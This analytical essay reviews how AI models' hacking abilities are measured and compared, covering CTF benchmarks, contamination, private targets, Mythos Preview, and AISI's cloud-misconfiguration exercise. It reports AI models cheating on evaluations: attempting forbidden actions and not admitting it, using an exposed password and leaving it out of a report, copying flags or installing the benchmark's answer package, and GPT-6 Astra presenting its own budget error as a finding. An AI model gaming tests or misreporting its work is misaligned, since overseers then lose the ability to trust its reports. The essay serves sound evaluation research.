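Asking a model afterwards whether it attempted a forbidden action is unreliable. In AISI's tests, models did not consistently admit to the attempts, and they described them as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the forbidden action either. Reasoning is harder to check in closed models because outsiders usually see only a summary, and even AISI lacked full access to it for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. An audit that relies on reasoning may therefore find more shortcuts in open-weight models simply because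 more of their reasoning is visible.

How a tester scores runs in which a model cheated can matter more than any difference between models. METR (2026) found so much cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks that the model's time horizon depended on how METR scored those runs. The 50% horizon was 11.3 hours if they counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. R&D World reports that leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, and that METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. At METR's doubling time of 4.2 months, the difference between 11.3 and 270 hours equals about 19 months of progress.

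METR normally counts cheating as failure. This is sensible when deciding how much to trust a model with work, but it can underestimate ability, because a model that took a shortcut might also have been able to do the task properly. Koyalwar describes a run in which the intended attack was already working when the agent came across an exposed password and used that instead. Its final report didn't mention the password.

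### The cost of checking

Automatic scoring costs almost nothing per run, but reading a transcript takes expert time. Graders in Al-Kaswan and colleagues' study often needed several hours per transcript at first, and later just under an hour. At the later pace, grading all 300 runs of the main test would take nearly 300 hours. Running the ten models once through all ten challenges costs about $70, so the expert time would cost far more than the runs.

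Simple automatic filters are a poor substitute for auditing transcripts. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* tests a filter based on the command that first revealed the flag. It marked 29.0% of the unsupported flags as suspicious, but also 28.2% of those with a visible attack, so it is nearly useless. The same command can be part of careful analysis in one run and find the flag by luck in another.

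Language models do better if the tester sets them up well. Al-Kaswan and colleagues had one model summarise each transcript and another mark the checkpoints, which took a few minutes per run. The best pair reached a kappa of 0.72 with the human graders, close to the 0.78 among the graders themselves. But with summaries by Grok 4.1 Fast, all four judge models agreed with the humans less often than chance would predict. A tester might not notice this problem without comparing the output with human grades.

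CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends starting with AI reviewers that flag too much and having people check what they find. CAISI combines the verdicts of several models, and its reviewers became more accurate when they were given the intended solution and examples of what to look for. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes Inspect Scout, a free tool for analyzing transcripts that AISI built with Meridian Labs. Some checks don't need a language model. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) includes a text search for commands that failed because a program was missing, which can reveal a faulty setup in seconds.

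How many transcripts to read depends on how common the problem is. If a shortcut occurs in 0.3% of runs, as online lookups did in CAISI's Cybench logs, a random sample of 100 transcripts has only a 26% chance of containing one. At 4.8%, the rate on CAISI's version of CVE-Bench, the chance is 99%. Reading a sample is therefore a good way to find common problems, but finding rare ones requires an automatic search of every run.

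Experts can also correct a score by reading a sample of transcripts. Suppose a model has 300 recorded successes in 400 runs, and experts read 60 of those successes at random and accept 48. The best estimate of the model's true score is then 60% rather than the recorded 75%, and reading only a sample adds a standard error of about 3.5 points. That would be precise enough to confirm a 20-point lead over another model but not a 5-point one. The experts should read some failures too, since a task that no agent could have completed won't appear among the successes.

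Publishing the transcripts would let other researchers help audit them, but it would also reveal solutions to the tasks. CAISI suggests releasing transcripts for a representative subset of tasks and keeping the rest private.

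## Whether results hold on targets the models have not met

An audit can confirm that an agent earned its success on a test target, but defenders and buyers care about targets outside the test. Those targets are usually new to the model, run other software alongside the flawed program, and come without a description of the flaw. Several experiments change one of these conditions while keeping the models the same, which shows how far the models' scores fall and whether their ranking changes.

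### Old challenges and live competitions

To find challenges that no model could have seen, *CTFusion* entered agents in five online hacking competitions in 2025, before anyone had published solutions. The agents shared one team account. A program between them and the competition's server kept each agent's progress separate and passed on only the first correct flag for each challenge, so the agents had little effect on the human contest.

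Three models each ran in two scaffolds, EnIGMA and D-CIPHER, with three tries per challenge and a cap of about $3 per try. The same six combinations also attempted 180 old challenges from NYU CTF Bench. On average they solved 14.4% of the old challenges and 6.3% of the live ones. The published percentages fit 176 live challenges, which gives these totals over the two scaffolds:

| Model | Old challenges solved, of 360 | Live challenges solved, of 352 |
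|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 61 | 26 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 54 | 22 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41 | 18 |

The models rank in the same order in both columns, but a difference of four solves between neighbouring models is too small to confirm that order. In D-CIPHER alone, each model solved nine or ten live challenges.

Contamination could explain the fall in scores. The old challenges date from 2017 to 2023, many have published solutions, and the training data of all three models runs to 2024 or later. Another possible explanation is that the live challenges were harder. CTFtime, a website that tracks competitions, gives each event a weight, and the weights suggest broadly similar difficulty. But each weight applies to a whole event, not to individual challenges, and the researchers call their analysis suggestive rather than conclusive.

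The pattern across models is slight evidence that the drop came from harder challenges rather than contamination. For all three models, the odds of solving a challenge (solved divided by unsolved) fell to between 38% and 42% of their former level. Harder challenges would produce a uniform fall like this. Contamination would do so only if the three models had learned about the same amount from published solutions, which is possible, since they probably trained on much of the same public web.

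Agents can also look up solutions during the test. When the researchers gave D-CIPHER a web search tool, its score on the old challenges rose from 68 to 130 solves out of 540 (12.59% to 24.07%). The agent began each challenge with a search, as human contestants often do. The logs contain 63 cases in which it copied a flag from an outside source and 8 in which it followed a published solution. In one case it installed the benchmark's own software package, which contained every flag. If each of these 71 cases accounts for one solve, the agent solved only 59 challenges (11%) without such help, fewer than the 68 it solved without web search. Testers can prevent lookups by restricting internet access, but this doesn't stop a model from using solutions it has already learned.

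### Telling memory from difficulty

*CTFusion* also tested GPT-4.1 and Gemini with an instruction not to use any knowledge of the challenge from training and to rely only on their own reasoning. Their solves on the old challenges fell from 49 to 35 of 360, which the paper treats as a sign of contamination. This is weak evidence, because a model can't reliably switch off what it has learned, and the instruction may also have discouraged it from using ordinary security knowledge. Giving the same instruction on live challenges would have tested for that effect, because a similar fall there could not have come from remembered solutions.

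A stronger control needs two models. Suppose that model *A* may have trained on the old challenges but not on the new ones, and that model *B* finished training before anyone published either set. The estimated effect of contamination on *A* is then

(*A*_old − *A*_new) − (*B*_old − *B*_new).

If *A* scores 40% on the old set and 20% on the new one, and *B*, which was trained before the old set was published, scores 30% and 20%, then difficulty accounts for 10 points of *A*'s fall and contamination for the other 10. Subtracting log-odds works better than subtracting percentages, because a change in difficulty moves percentages less when they are near 0% or 100%. No useful model predates challenges from 2017, but a tester could save a copy of an open-weight model today and use it as *B* on competitions held later.

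A tester could also plot a model's success rate against the date of each challenge. Challenges are unlikely to become suddenly harder on the day a particular model's training data ends, so a sharp drop in success at that date would point to contamination, especially if other models' success rates dropped at their own cutoff dates. CTFtime recorded 192 online competitions between January and August 2025, which is enough for this analysis.

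Another approach is to rewrite old challenges. Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026), in *Capture the Flags*, wrote a program that turns one Python challenge into 23 variants with the same behaviour and the same flaw but different code. Nine models, four of them at two levels of reasoning effort, attempted 16 challenges and all their variants, with these average results:

| Version of the code | Solved |
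|---|---|
| Original | 98.0% |
| Variables, functions and classes renamed | 97.3% |
| Unused loops, conditions, functions and comments added | 64.0% |
| Renamed, with all those additions | 55.7% |
| Processed by a tool that encrypts text and compresses the code | 28.4% |

Renaming made almost no difference, though it should hurt a model that merely recognises a familiar text. The larger falls in performance under the heavier rewrites probably reflect extra work. Runs that reached the 200,000-token limit accounted for 97.9% of all failures, and repeated wrong flags for only 1.1%. Models that were recalling flags would also have succeeded on the heavier rewrites, since the programs still do the same thing and presumably hide the same flags. A rewrite is a clean test of memory only if it leaves the difficulty unchanged, as renaming seems to.

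However, Honarvar and colleagues chose easy challenges that leading models could already solve, so the models' results differed little on the original versions. Across all versions, Gemini 3 Pro was clearly first and Mistral's Magistral clearly last, with most of the others close together.

Newer models also rarely seem to recall flags directly. In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, human experts attributed only 9 of 1,056 correct flags to memory. Contamination can be much worse when a test's questions have published answers, as it was in the Splunk log investigation.

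*Sifting the Noise* (2026) reports a check that takes very little work, using a public collection of code samples that models had to sort into vulnerable and safe. Given only a sample's file name, three models were right 49.8% to 51.6% of the time, no better than guessing. The models are therefore unlikely to have memorised the labels, but they could still have known the code, so the researchers also tested the agent on five projects whose flawed code and fixes both appeared 10 to 12 months after the training cutoff. The agent still did well.

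Many designers of public tests rely on recent targets instead. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026) notes that Cybench draws on competitions from 2022 to 2024 and CVE-Bench on flaws from 2023 and 2024. This protection is temporary, because a model released in 2026 may have been trained on several accounts of a flaw that was new to models in 2024.

### More services around the flaw

A real server usually runs several services, most without a known flaw. To test how much this matters, Luo, Dai and colleagues (2026) built 300 servers for *The Emergence of Autonomous Penetration Capabilities in Large Language Model-Powered AI Systems*. Every server has one vulnerable service. Half also have one secure service, such as a database or mail server, and the other half have three. The agent receives only the server's address and has about 40 minutes and 40 steps to gain command-line access. A server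 counts as compromised if any of three runs succeeds.

| Model | One secure service | Three secure services |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.3% | 68.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 68.0% | 66.0% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 53.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 50.0% | 44.7% |
| GLM-4.7 | 47.3% | 49.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46.0% | 40.0% |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 | 46.0% | 45.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 46.0% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 43.3% | 39.3% |
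| ERNIE 5.0 | 42.7% | 36.0% |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | 40.0% | 40.7% |
| Hunyuan 2.0 | 36.0% | 31.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 29.3% | 17.3% |
| MiniMax M2 | 27.3% | 24.0% |
| MiniMax M2.1 | 27.3% | 28.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 21.3% | 25.3% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 18.0% | 14.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16.0% | 12.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 12.0% | 10.7% |

Adding two secure services lowered the models' average from 38.9% to 36.2%, a drop of less than 3 percentage points. Luo and colleagues report this as a relative difference of 7.3%. The models ranked almost the same with and without them (the rank correlation is about 0.97). Only Qwen3-32B lost more than 7 points, and four models did slightly better with the extra services, probably by chance.

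The added services were a fairly mild distraction because they were current versions with no known weakness for the agent to pursue. Decoys can waste more of an agent's time on a whole network, as they did in *AgentCyberRange*.

The 300 servers contain only 30 distinct vulnerabilities, each on ten servers, so they provide much less information than 300 unrelated targets would. The published 95% interval for MiniMax M2.1's success rate on the simpler servers is 21% to 35%, which treats the 150 servers as independent. If success depended only on the vulnerability, the interval would be about 15% to 45%, and Gemini 3 Pro's 16-point lead over Kimi K2 Thinking would represent about five vulnerabilities. The comparison between simpler and busier servers is less affected because both groups contain the same 30 vulnerabilities.

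Luo and colleagues attribute 46% of failures to inadequate tools and 42% to models misusing them. The agents relied on Metasploit, a public library of ready-made attacks, which lacked attacks for some of the flaws. Better tools might therefore have raised most of the scores. Models misused tools by, for example, running scans that missed the vulnerable service or choosing the wrong settings for a suitable attack. In the remaining failures, agents kept attacking secure services, kept scanning when they already knew enough, or reached the limit on conversation length.

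The library can also contain attacks on flaws disclosed after a model's knowledge ends. Gemini 3 Pro's knowledge ends in January 2025, yet it broke into a server through a flaw disclosed that April, because Metasploit already contained the attack. Such a success shows that an agent can use fresh information, which matters in practice, but it is weak evidence that the agent could exploit a flaw nobody has published.

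### What the agent knows in advance

Information about the flaw changes scores far more than extra services do. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024), Fang, Bindu and colleagues reported that GPT-4 exploited 13 of 15 targets (87%) when it had the public description of the flaw and only 1 (7%) when it did not. According to *Hackers or Hallucinators?*, 73% of the flaws came after GPT-4's training cutoff, so the model could not have learned most of the descriptions in training.

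A newer experiment shows what such help does to the gap between models. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation*, tested agents on flaws in the kernels of Linux and Windows, the kernel being the core of an operating system. To succeed, an agent has to gain a specified kind of control over the kernel, and merely crashing it is not enough. The agent always receives a description of the flaw and the patch that fixed it. In one of two settings it also receives a proof of concept, an example program that serves as a starting point. These are the five strongest of the eleven combinations of model and scaffold:

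| Model | Scaffold | Linux, without example | Linux, with example | Windows, without example | Windows, with example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Code | 14 of 25 | 23 of 25 | 1 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 7 of 25 | 19 of 25 | 0 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 | Codex | 5 of 25 | 12 of 25 | 1 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | OpenCode | 4 of 25 | 10 of 25 | 0 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
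| GPT-5.3-Codex | Codex | 3 of 25 | 6 of 25 | 1 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

On Linux, the ranking is the same with and without the example, but the gaps differ. Opus's lead over Sonnet in Claude Code shrank from 28 points to 16, while its lead over GPT-5.4 grew from 36 to 44. On Windows, no combination solved more than one task without the example, so the test could separate strong models from weak ones only when they had the example.

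Most of these scores come from a single run per task. When Jang and colleagues repeated the Linux test five times with the example, GPT-5.4 solved between 8 and 13 of the 25 tasks per run. Differences of one or two tasks in the table therefore mean little.

An agent without a description has to find the flaw before it can exploit it, and an ordinary test counts a failure at either stage in the same way. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reconnaissance and Exploitation*, separated the stages on 70 test websites with known flaws. The agent first has to name the flaw. If it gets this wrong, the testers tell it the answer, so that it can attempt the exploit anyway. They ran two models in two scaffolds, with and without a knowledge base of attack templates:

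| Scaffold | Model | Found, without templates | Exploited, without templates | Found, with templates | Exploited, with templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hexstrike-AI | Gemini 3 Pro | 38 of 70 | 43 of 70 | 61 of 70 | 57 of 70 |
| Hexstrike-AI | GPT-5 | 33 of 70 | 38 of 70 | 56 of 70 | 54 of 70 |
| CyberStrikeAI | Gemini 3 Pro | 43 of 70 | 39 of 70 | 59 of 70 | 54 of 70 |
| CyberStrikeAI | GPT-5 | 32 of 70 | 31 of 70 | 61 of 70 | 45 of 70 |

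There is little sign in the study's results that agents are much better at exploiting flaws than at finding them under equal conditions. Without templates, the four combinations found 52% of the flaws on average and exploited 54%. With templates, they found 85% and exploited 75%. The study's abstract concludes that there is a large gap between the two abilities, but it compares a success rate of up to 90% at exploitation, from an agent that had the templates, with about 50% at finding flaws, from agents that did not.

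Testing discovery and exploitation separately is still useful. In a second experiment, Yu and colleagues ran Gemini 3 Pro in five scaffolds on 50 of the websites. Without templates, the agents succeeded in 142 of 250 exploitation attempts (57%). The researchers report 51 cases in which an agent missed the flaw but exploited it once they had named it. If all 51 cases were among these 250 attempts, a test that required agents to find the flaw themselves would have recorded only 91 successes (36%).

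*PentestEval* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) divides the work more finely. Fixed tools collect the same profile of the target for every model, and each later stage is then scored separately. Choosing the next step of an attack and writing the exploit were among the weakest stages, with average scores of about 0.25. The models ranged from GPT-3.5 to Claude 3.7, so these scores are weak evidence about current ones. Because every model gets the same profile, the test does not measure differences in how well models explore a target, which may matter a great deal against a real network.

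### BB Arena's unpublished targets

Testers can also keep their targets private, as AISI and Irregular do. Axios reported in July 2026 that US federal agencies had until 1 August to set up a classified process for testing the abilities of leading models.

BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* publishes a ranking based on 100 private targets, last updated on 25 November 2026. The targets are websites and APIs with flaws drawn from the maker's own security research. Agents get no source code or hints. Each target has four steps, from the first break to the completed chain, and counts as solved only if the agent proves all four. For each step, the target's checking program must have detected the action, and the agent's transcript must contain a proof specific to that copy of the target. These checks make it hard to score by guessing or falsely claiming success.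 Agents get a second attempt.

| Model | Targets solved, of 100 | Steps proved, of 400 | Cost per solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 22 | 178 | $41.97 |
| Grok 4.6 | 21 | 175 | $19.01 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21 | 168 | $1.59 |
| Grok 4.7 | 18 | 152 | $41.55 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 12 | 132 | $14.84 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12 | 129 | $16.19 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 5 | 88 | $9.01 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0 | 18 | – |

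The top three are effectively tied. Even Claude Opus 5's ten-point lead over Kimi K3.1 Pro is less than two standard errors if their results are independent, although a target-by-target comparison might give stronger evidence of a difference. On the targets they did not solve, Opus proved an average of 1.2 steps and Kimi 1.0, so Opus's advantage is mostly in completing chains.

BB Arena tested 31 configurations but ranks only 20, because safety refusals stopped each of the other 11 on more than ten targets. The ranking has no Google models and includes neither GPT-6.2 Astra nor Claude Fable 5.2. It therefore covers only models that will attempt the work, and 22 is not a good estimate of what the most capable models could do with their safeguards off.

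The site also offers black-box targets as training material for AI models. Low scores help advertise that product, so, as with Simbian's test, the reported difficulty is more suspect than the ranking of the models. Outsiders can't check whether all 100 targets are solvable. The training material could also make the test's secrecy less effective, because a model trained on similar targets from the same maker might gain an advantage without having seen the test.

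In both tests, the best model's odds of success are about three times the median model's, but the gap in percentage points is much smaller on BB Arena than on the 300 servers. On the 300 servers, the best model broke into 69% of the simpler servers and the median model 43%, a gap of 27 points. On BB Arena, the best ranked model solved 22% and the median 9%, a gap of 13 points. Much of this difference comes from the difficulty of the targets, since requiring all four steps pushes every score towards zero and leaves less room for a gap in points.

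The choice of models matters too. Those in the 300-server test were released over 18 months, from June 2024 to December 2025, so some were well behind the leaders. BB Arena's ranking mostly covers models released around the same time and leaves out models that refuse, some of which may be very strong.

A time limit may have narrowed the range of scores further. Of the 20 ranked configurations, 14 averaged between 23 and 26 minutes per target, which suggests a common limit. Such a limit would have favoured fast services such as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which produced 146 tokens per second, over slower ones such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, which produced 26. GPT-6 Sol did not refuse but ran for only 6 minutes on average, so its low score could come from stopping early.

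### Changes that reorder the models

Live challenges, additional services and missing information generally lowered scores without changing the order of models that were far apart. One would expect this if each change mainly makes the task harder and so reduces every model's odds of success by a similar factor.

A change is more likely to reorder the models when it supplies something that some of them lack more than others. In the CyberStrikeAI scaffold, attack templates raised the number of flaws that GPT-5 found from 32 to 61 and the number that Gemini 3 Pro found from 43 to 59. GPT-5 went from 11 behind to 2 ahead, and although that final lead could easily be chance, GPT-5 clearly gained more from the templates. Contamination can also reorder the models if one has read more of the solutions than another, as can safeguards that stop only some of the models.

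A large lead on old targets is therefore decent evidence of a lead on new targets of the same kind, even if the scores are far too high. This may not hold for networks without a planted route, where models that score similarly on ordinary challenges may be much further apart, as they were on Zero Energy.

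## Comparisons on real software and working systems

Even a private target such as BB Arena's contains flaws that someone planted. Real software may have flaws that nobody knows about, or none worth finding, and its owners may have already searched it many times. When AISI published its first range results for Mythos Preview in April 2026, it said it also planned to track how well AI finds flaws in real systems and breaks into them. Such evidence has since built up, but it rarely comes from two models doing the same work under the same conditions.

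### What Mythos Preview found

Anthropic released Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing, a programme to secure important software. They received up to $100 million in free usage. Anthropic claimed that the model was much better than earlier ones at finding software flaws and at exploiting them. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence for both claims.

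The case is stronger for exploitation. Epoch AI combined about fifteen security tests, mostly on building exploits, into one index. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). The intervals overlap, although much of the uncertainty is probably about the trend line, which both models share. The index includes results that Anthropic and OpenAI reported on their own tests. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the best open-weight model 6 to 7 months behind closed ones on cybersecurity, at the upper end of AISI's estimate.

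Epoch AI gives two reasons why some earlier comparisons showed Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 about level. Some testers had used an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, while Anthropic's partners received a much stronger version in April. Other testers had the April version but used tests that both models had nearly saturated. Those results were accurate but poor evidence about the model the partners were using.

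The evidence on finding flaws comes from real software. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of newly recorded flaws rated high or critical was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it, or 3.6 times that level, in May. But if the organisations also searched 3.6 times as hard, the model found no more per unit of effort than earlier tools had. The free credits make it hard to tell how much harder they searched.

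The partners' reports are enthusiastic. Mozilla rated Mythos Preview as highly as elite security researchers, though the model found no new classes of flaw. Palo Alto Networks said that frontier models, including OpenAI's, did a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks. Epoch AI cautions that the partners aren't neutral because they received free credits. The reports would be more useful if they included what an older model found in the same code on the same budget.

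The closest thing to such a comparison is a private Anthropic test in which a model must find a flaw in an open-source program and at least crash it. Mythos Preview succeeded 76.7% of the time and Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded 61.5% of the time, so Mythos Preview's odds of success were about twice as high (3.3 to 1, compared with 1.6 to 1). The lead is clear but not enormous, and part of it may come from skill at exploiting flaws rather than finding them.

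Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview was a large advance in exploitation but that its advantage in discovery on a fixed budget is uncertain. It expects the discovery advantage to be mainly fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws matter. Exploitation skill helps with discovery because a model that can build a working exploit can check that a suspected flaw is real.

### One search after another in curl

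Mythos Preview's weakest result was on curl, a widely used data-transfer library and one of the most heavily audited pieces of software in the world. Several AI scanners had already searched it. Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was more advanced than the earlier tools, and Epoch AI infers that those tools had already found everything Mythos Preview would have found.

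AISLE, a company whose AI system finds and repairs software flaws, also searched curl. Its founder, Stanislav Fort, says in a comment on the essay *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated? Yes and no* that AISLE found six confirmed flaws after Mythos Preview had searched the code and the maintainers had fixed the flaws they knew of. If those six were already there when Mythos Preview searched, its low count wasn't due to a lack of flaws. But AISLE may have spent more effort, and finding six flaws to Mythos Preview's one doesn't show that its system is better in general.

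When one search follows another, the later searcher can't find what the earlier one has removed. It would be fairer to give both systems the same frozen copy of the code and keep their findings secret from each other. If one finds *n*₁ flaws, the other finds *n*₂, and *m* of these are the same, the total number of flaws is roughly

*n*₁*n*₂ / *m*.

If one system found 20 flaws and another found 15, with 10 found by both, the code would contain about 30 flaws. The first system would have found two thirds of them and the second would have found half. The estimate is too low if some flaws are easy for both systems and others are hard for both, which is likely. Even so, it gives a rough idea of how many flaws both systems missed, which a count from a single search can't provide.

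### Eight cheap models and one flaw

AISLE had joined the debate within days of Anthropic's announcement. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort extracted the relevant code for flaws that Anthropic had showcased and gave it to small, cheap models. Anthropic's main example was a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. All eight models tested found it in a single request without tools, including one that cost $0.11 per million tokens. Fort concluded that a company's lasting advantage in AI security lies in the system around the model, not in the model itself.

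According to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated? Yes and no*, some security experts doubted Anthropic's account, and Bruce Schneier called it a marketing stunt. If older models could do largely the same things, Anthropic had less reason to restrict access.

Fort also tested the eight models on a subtler, 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD, and graded their answers from A+ to F. Qwen3 32B, which had rated the severity of the FreeBSD flaw perfectly, got the F for calling the OpenBSD code robust. Fort takes such reversals as evidence that no model is best across security tasks. Some of the reversals could be due to chance, because each model gave only one or a few answers on each piece of code.

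A more serious problem is that a program that answered "vulnerable" to everything would also have found the FreeBSD flaw every time. After the post appeared, a reader reported that one of the models still saw a flaw in the repaired code. Fort then ran both versions through seven models and published the results:

| Model | Flagged the flawed code | Cleared the repaired code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
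| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 |

Four of the seven models gave the same answer whether or not the flaw was there. Only GPT-OSS-120b was right every time. Fort did not run Mythos Preview on either version, so the experiment can't show whether it would have done better.

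False alarms matter so much because most code is sound. If a share *π* of functions is flawed, and a model flags a share *s* of the flawed ones and a share *f* of the sound ones, then the share of its alarms that are real is

*πs* / (*πs* + (1 − *π*)*f*).

Suppose 5 of 10,000 functions are flawed and a model catches all 5. If it also flags 5% of the sound functions, about 1 alarm in 100 is real. If it flags only 0.1% of them, about 1 in 3 is real. Two models that both find every flaw can therefore leave people with very different numbers of false alarms to check.

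The main objection to the eight-of-eight result is that Fort had already done the hardest part by choosing the code. Fort largely accepts this, and writes that the models got hints as well as the right function, that their results are an upper bound on what they would do in a fully autonomous scan, and that nobody tested them as agents. None of the models found the step Fort considers most creative in Mythos Preview's exploit. They proposed alternatives, which Fort didn't test.

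Fort replies that a well-designed system narrows the search before the model sees the code, and that cheap models can make up for weaker judgement by reading everything. AISLE's record supports this better than the results from the eight models do. Fort reports over 180 externally confirmed flaws in more than 30 projects since mid-2025, well before Mythos Preview existed. AISLE used several companies' models for this work, including Anthropic's. AISLE later reported that a simple pipeline rediscovered one of Mythos Preview's flaws without being steered to the code, though it did less well on flaws AISLE itself had found.

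Both sides could be right, as an invented example shows:

| Chance of success at each stage | Strong model | Cheap model |
|---|---|---|
| Looks at the right code | 60% | 20% |
| Spots the flaw there | 95% | 90% |
| Confirms that it is real | 90% | 30% |
| Builds a working exploit | 70% | 10% |
| All four | 36% | 0.5% |

The models hardly differ in the second row, which corresponds to Fort's FreeBSD test, but the strong model completes the whole chain about 66 times as often. However, a defender may only need to find the flaw, which the strong model does 57% of the time and the cheap one 18%. If the cheap model costs a tenth as much, ten independent tries with it would cost the same as one with the strong model and would find the flaw 86% of the time, though they would also produce ten rounds of false alarms.

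To separate these skills, a tester could take flaws that became public after every model's training and set each model four tasks:

- Search the whole codebase without hints.
- Judge a single function, without knowing whether it is flawed.
- Judge the repaired version of the same function in a separate session.
- Build an exploit from a description of the flaw.

A model that judges single functions well but fails on the whole codebase has trouble choosing where to look. One that flags the repaired version raises false alarms. The tester should include Mythos Preview or a successor and give every model the same budget. To test Fort's claim about systems, the tester would also need to run a strong model and a cheap one, each in both AISLE's system and a plain scaffold. If the claim is right, changing the system should change the results more than changing the model.

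### AISI's search of its own cloud system

Working systems can also be insecure because of how their owners set them up, even if the software has no flaws. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise in which the institute used several frontier models to attack a staging copy of its own research platform, which runs on Amazon's cloud. The copy had the same defences as the live system but no real users or data. The attacker started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach other people's data or credentials.

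AISI used three methods: a coding agent reviewed the source code, an autonomous agent probed the running system, and a security researcher worked with a model and approved each action. The source code review was the easiest to set up and produced the most reports labelled high or critical. Many of the reported problems were less serious than the model suggested or not exploitable, and some were deliberate design choices. Only the most experienced engineers could assess these reports, so the source code review took the most human time, although it had seemed to need the least.

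The autonomous agent and the researcher working with a model both found a misconfiguration that let an ordinary user reach other users' work and data. Exploiting it took five steps. AISI's engineers found the path unintuitive and thought a routine review would probably have missed it. One model found it using less than £150 of tokens.

That figure excludes the engineers' time, which must have cost far more over two weeks, and it may also exclude failed attempts. The whole project used less than £1,000 in tokens, so finding the path cost less than that in tokens, even counting any failed searches. At that price, defenders have a strong reason to run such searches themselves, whichever model ranks first.

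AISI reports that every model found something worth fixing, that the most capable ones chained several flaws together, and that different models suited different methods. It does not name the models or give their scores. Even with names and scores, results from one system could not rank the models, because a model that missed the five-step path might have found a different path on another company's network. The methods also involved different amounts of human help, so a model might look better because it worked with a more skilled researcher.

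Unlike AISI's undefended ranges, the exercise provides evidence on detection. One basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity, while a more advanced system flagged some of it, including repeated attempts to obtain credentials. Whether a company notices such an agent could therefore depend on which monitoring system it uses. AISI doesn't say how quickly a security team would have responded.

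### A similar gap outside security

Epoch AI has compared test scores with real work more directly, using tasks from its own research and publishing. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models tested met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's general index of benchmark scores.

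In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), people grade each piece of work against the requirements an employee's work would have to meet, and the percentage score is the share it satisfies. A task scored at 65% counts as failed because someone still has to find and fix the mistakes. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token budget so low for the models it was testing that 22% of their runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a finding about the models.

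In that October round, the two companies' previous models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, tied at 65%. The 17-point gap a few weeks later may be based on few tasks, since Mantell and Stewart report that the October round had only 11. If the November round was about the same size, and the difference between the two newer models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, the average gap would have a standard error of about 7.5 points. Claude Fable 5.2 would then probably be better at this kind of work, but its lead could be much smaller or larger than 17 points.

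Models that tie on a general index can also differ in particular fields. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives the previous pair's general scores as 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. On software engineering, Claude led by 167 to 164. That score would be more useful to a company that needs a model for programming.

Tests based on real work can also disagree. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 professional tasks in eleven fields, including cybersecurity, but rates it poor at software engineering. The GDPx and Epoch AI results can both be correct, because Epoch AI's research and graphics tasks differ from work in chip design or law. Neither shows which model is better at security. Even GDPx would have only about 19 tasks per field if they were divided equally,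 too few to detect any but a large difference.

### What public counts leave out

The most obvious field measure of security ability is the number of flaws that outsiders have confirmed. Fort, in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, counts three FreeBSD flaws each for Anthropic and AISLE in the same release cycle and presents this as a match. The flaws are real, but the tie is very weak evidence that the systems are equally good. With three findings each, the true rates of finding flaws could differ by up to a factor of seven in either direction at 95% confidence.

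The tally also depends on the start date. AISLE notes that FreeBSD published one of Anthropic's three advisories on 26 March, just before the April window, and that without it AISLE would lead three to two. AISLE deserves credit for including the advisory, but a less scrupulous company could have excluded it by starting the count a few days later.

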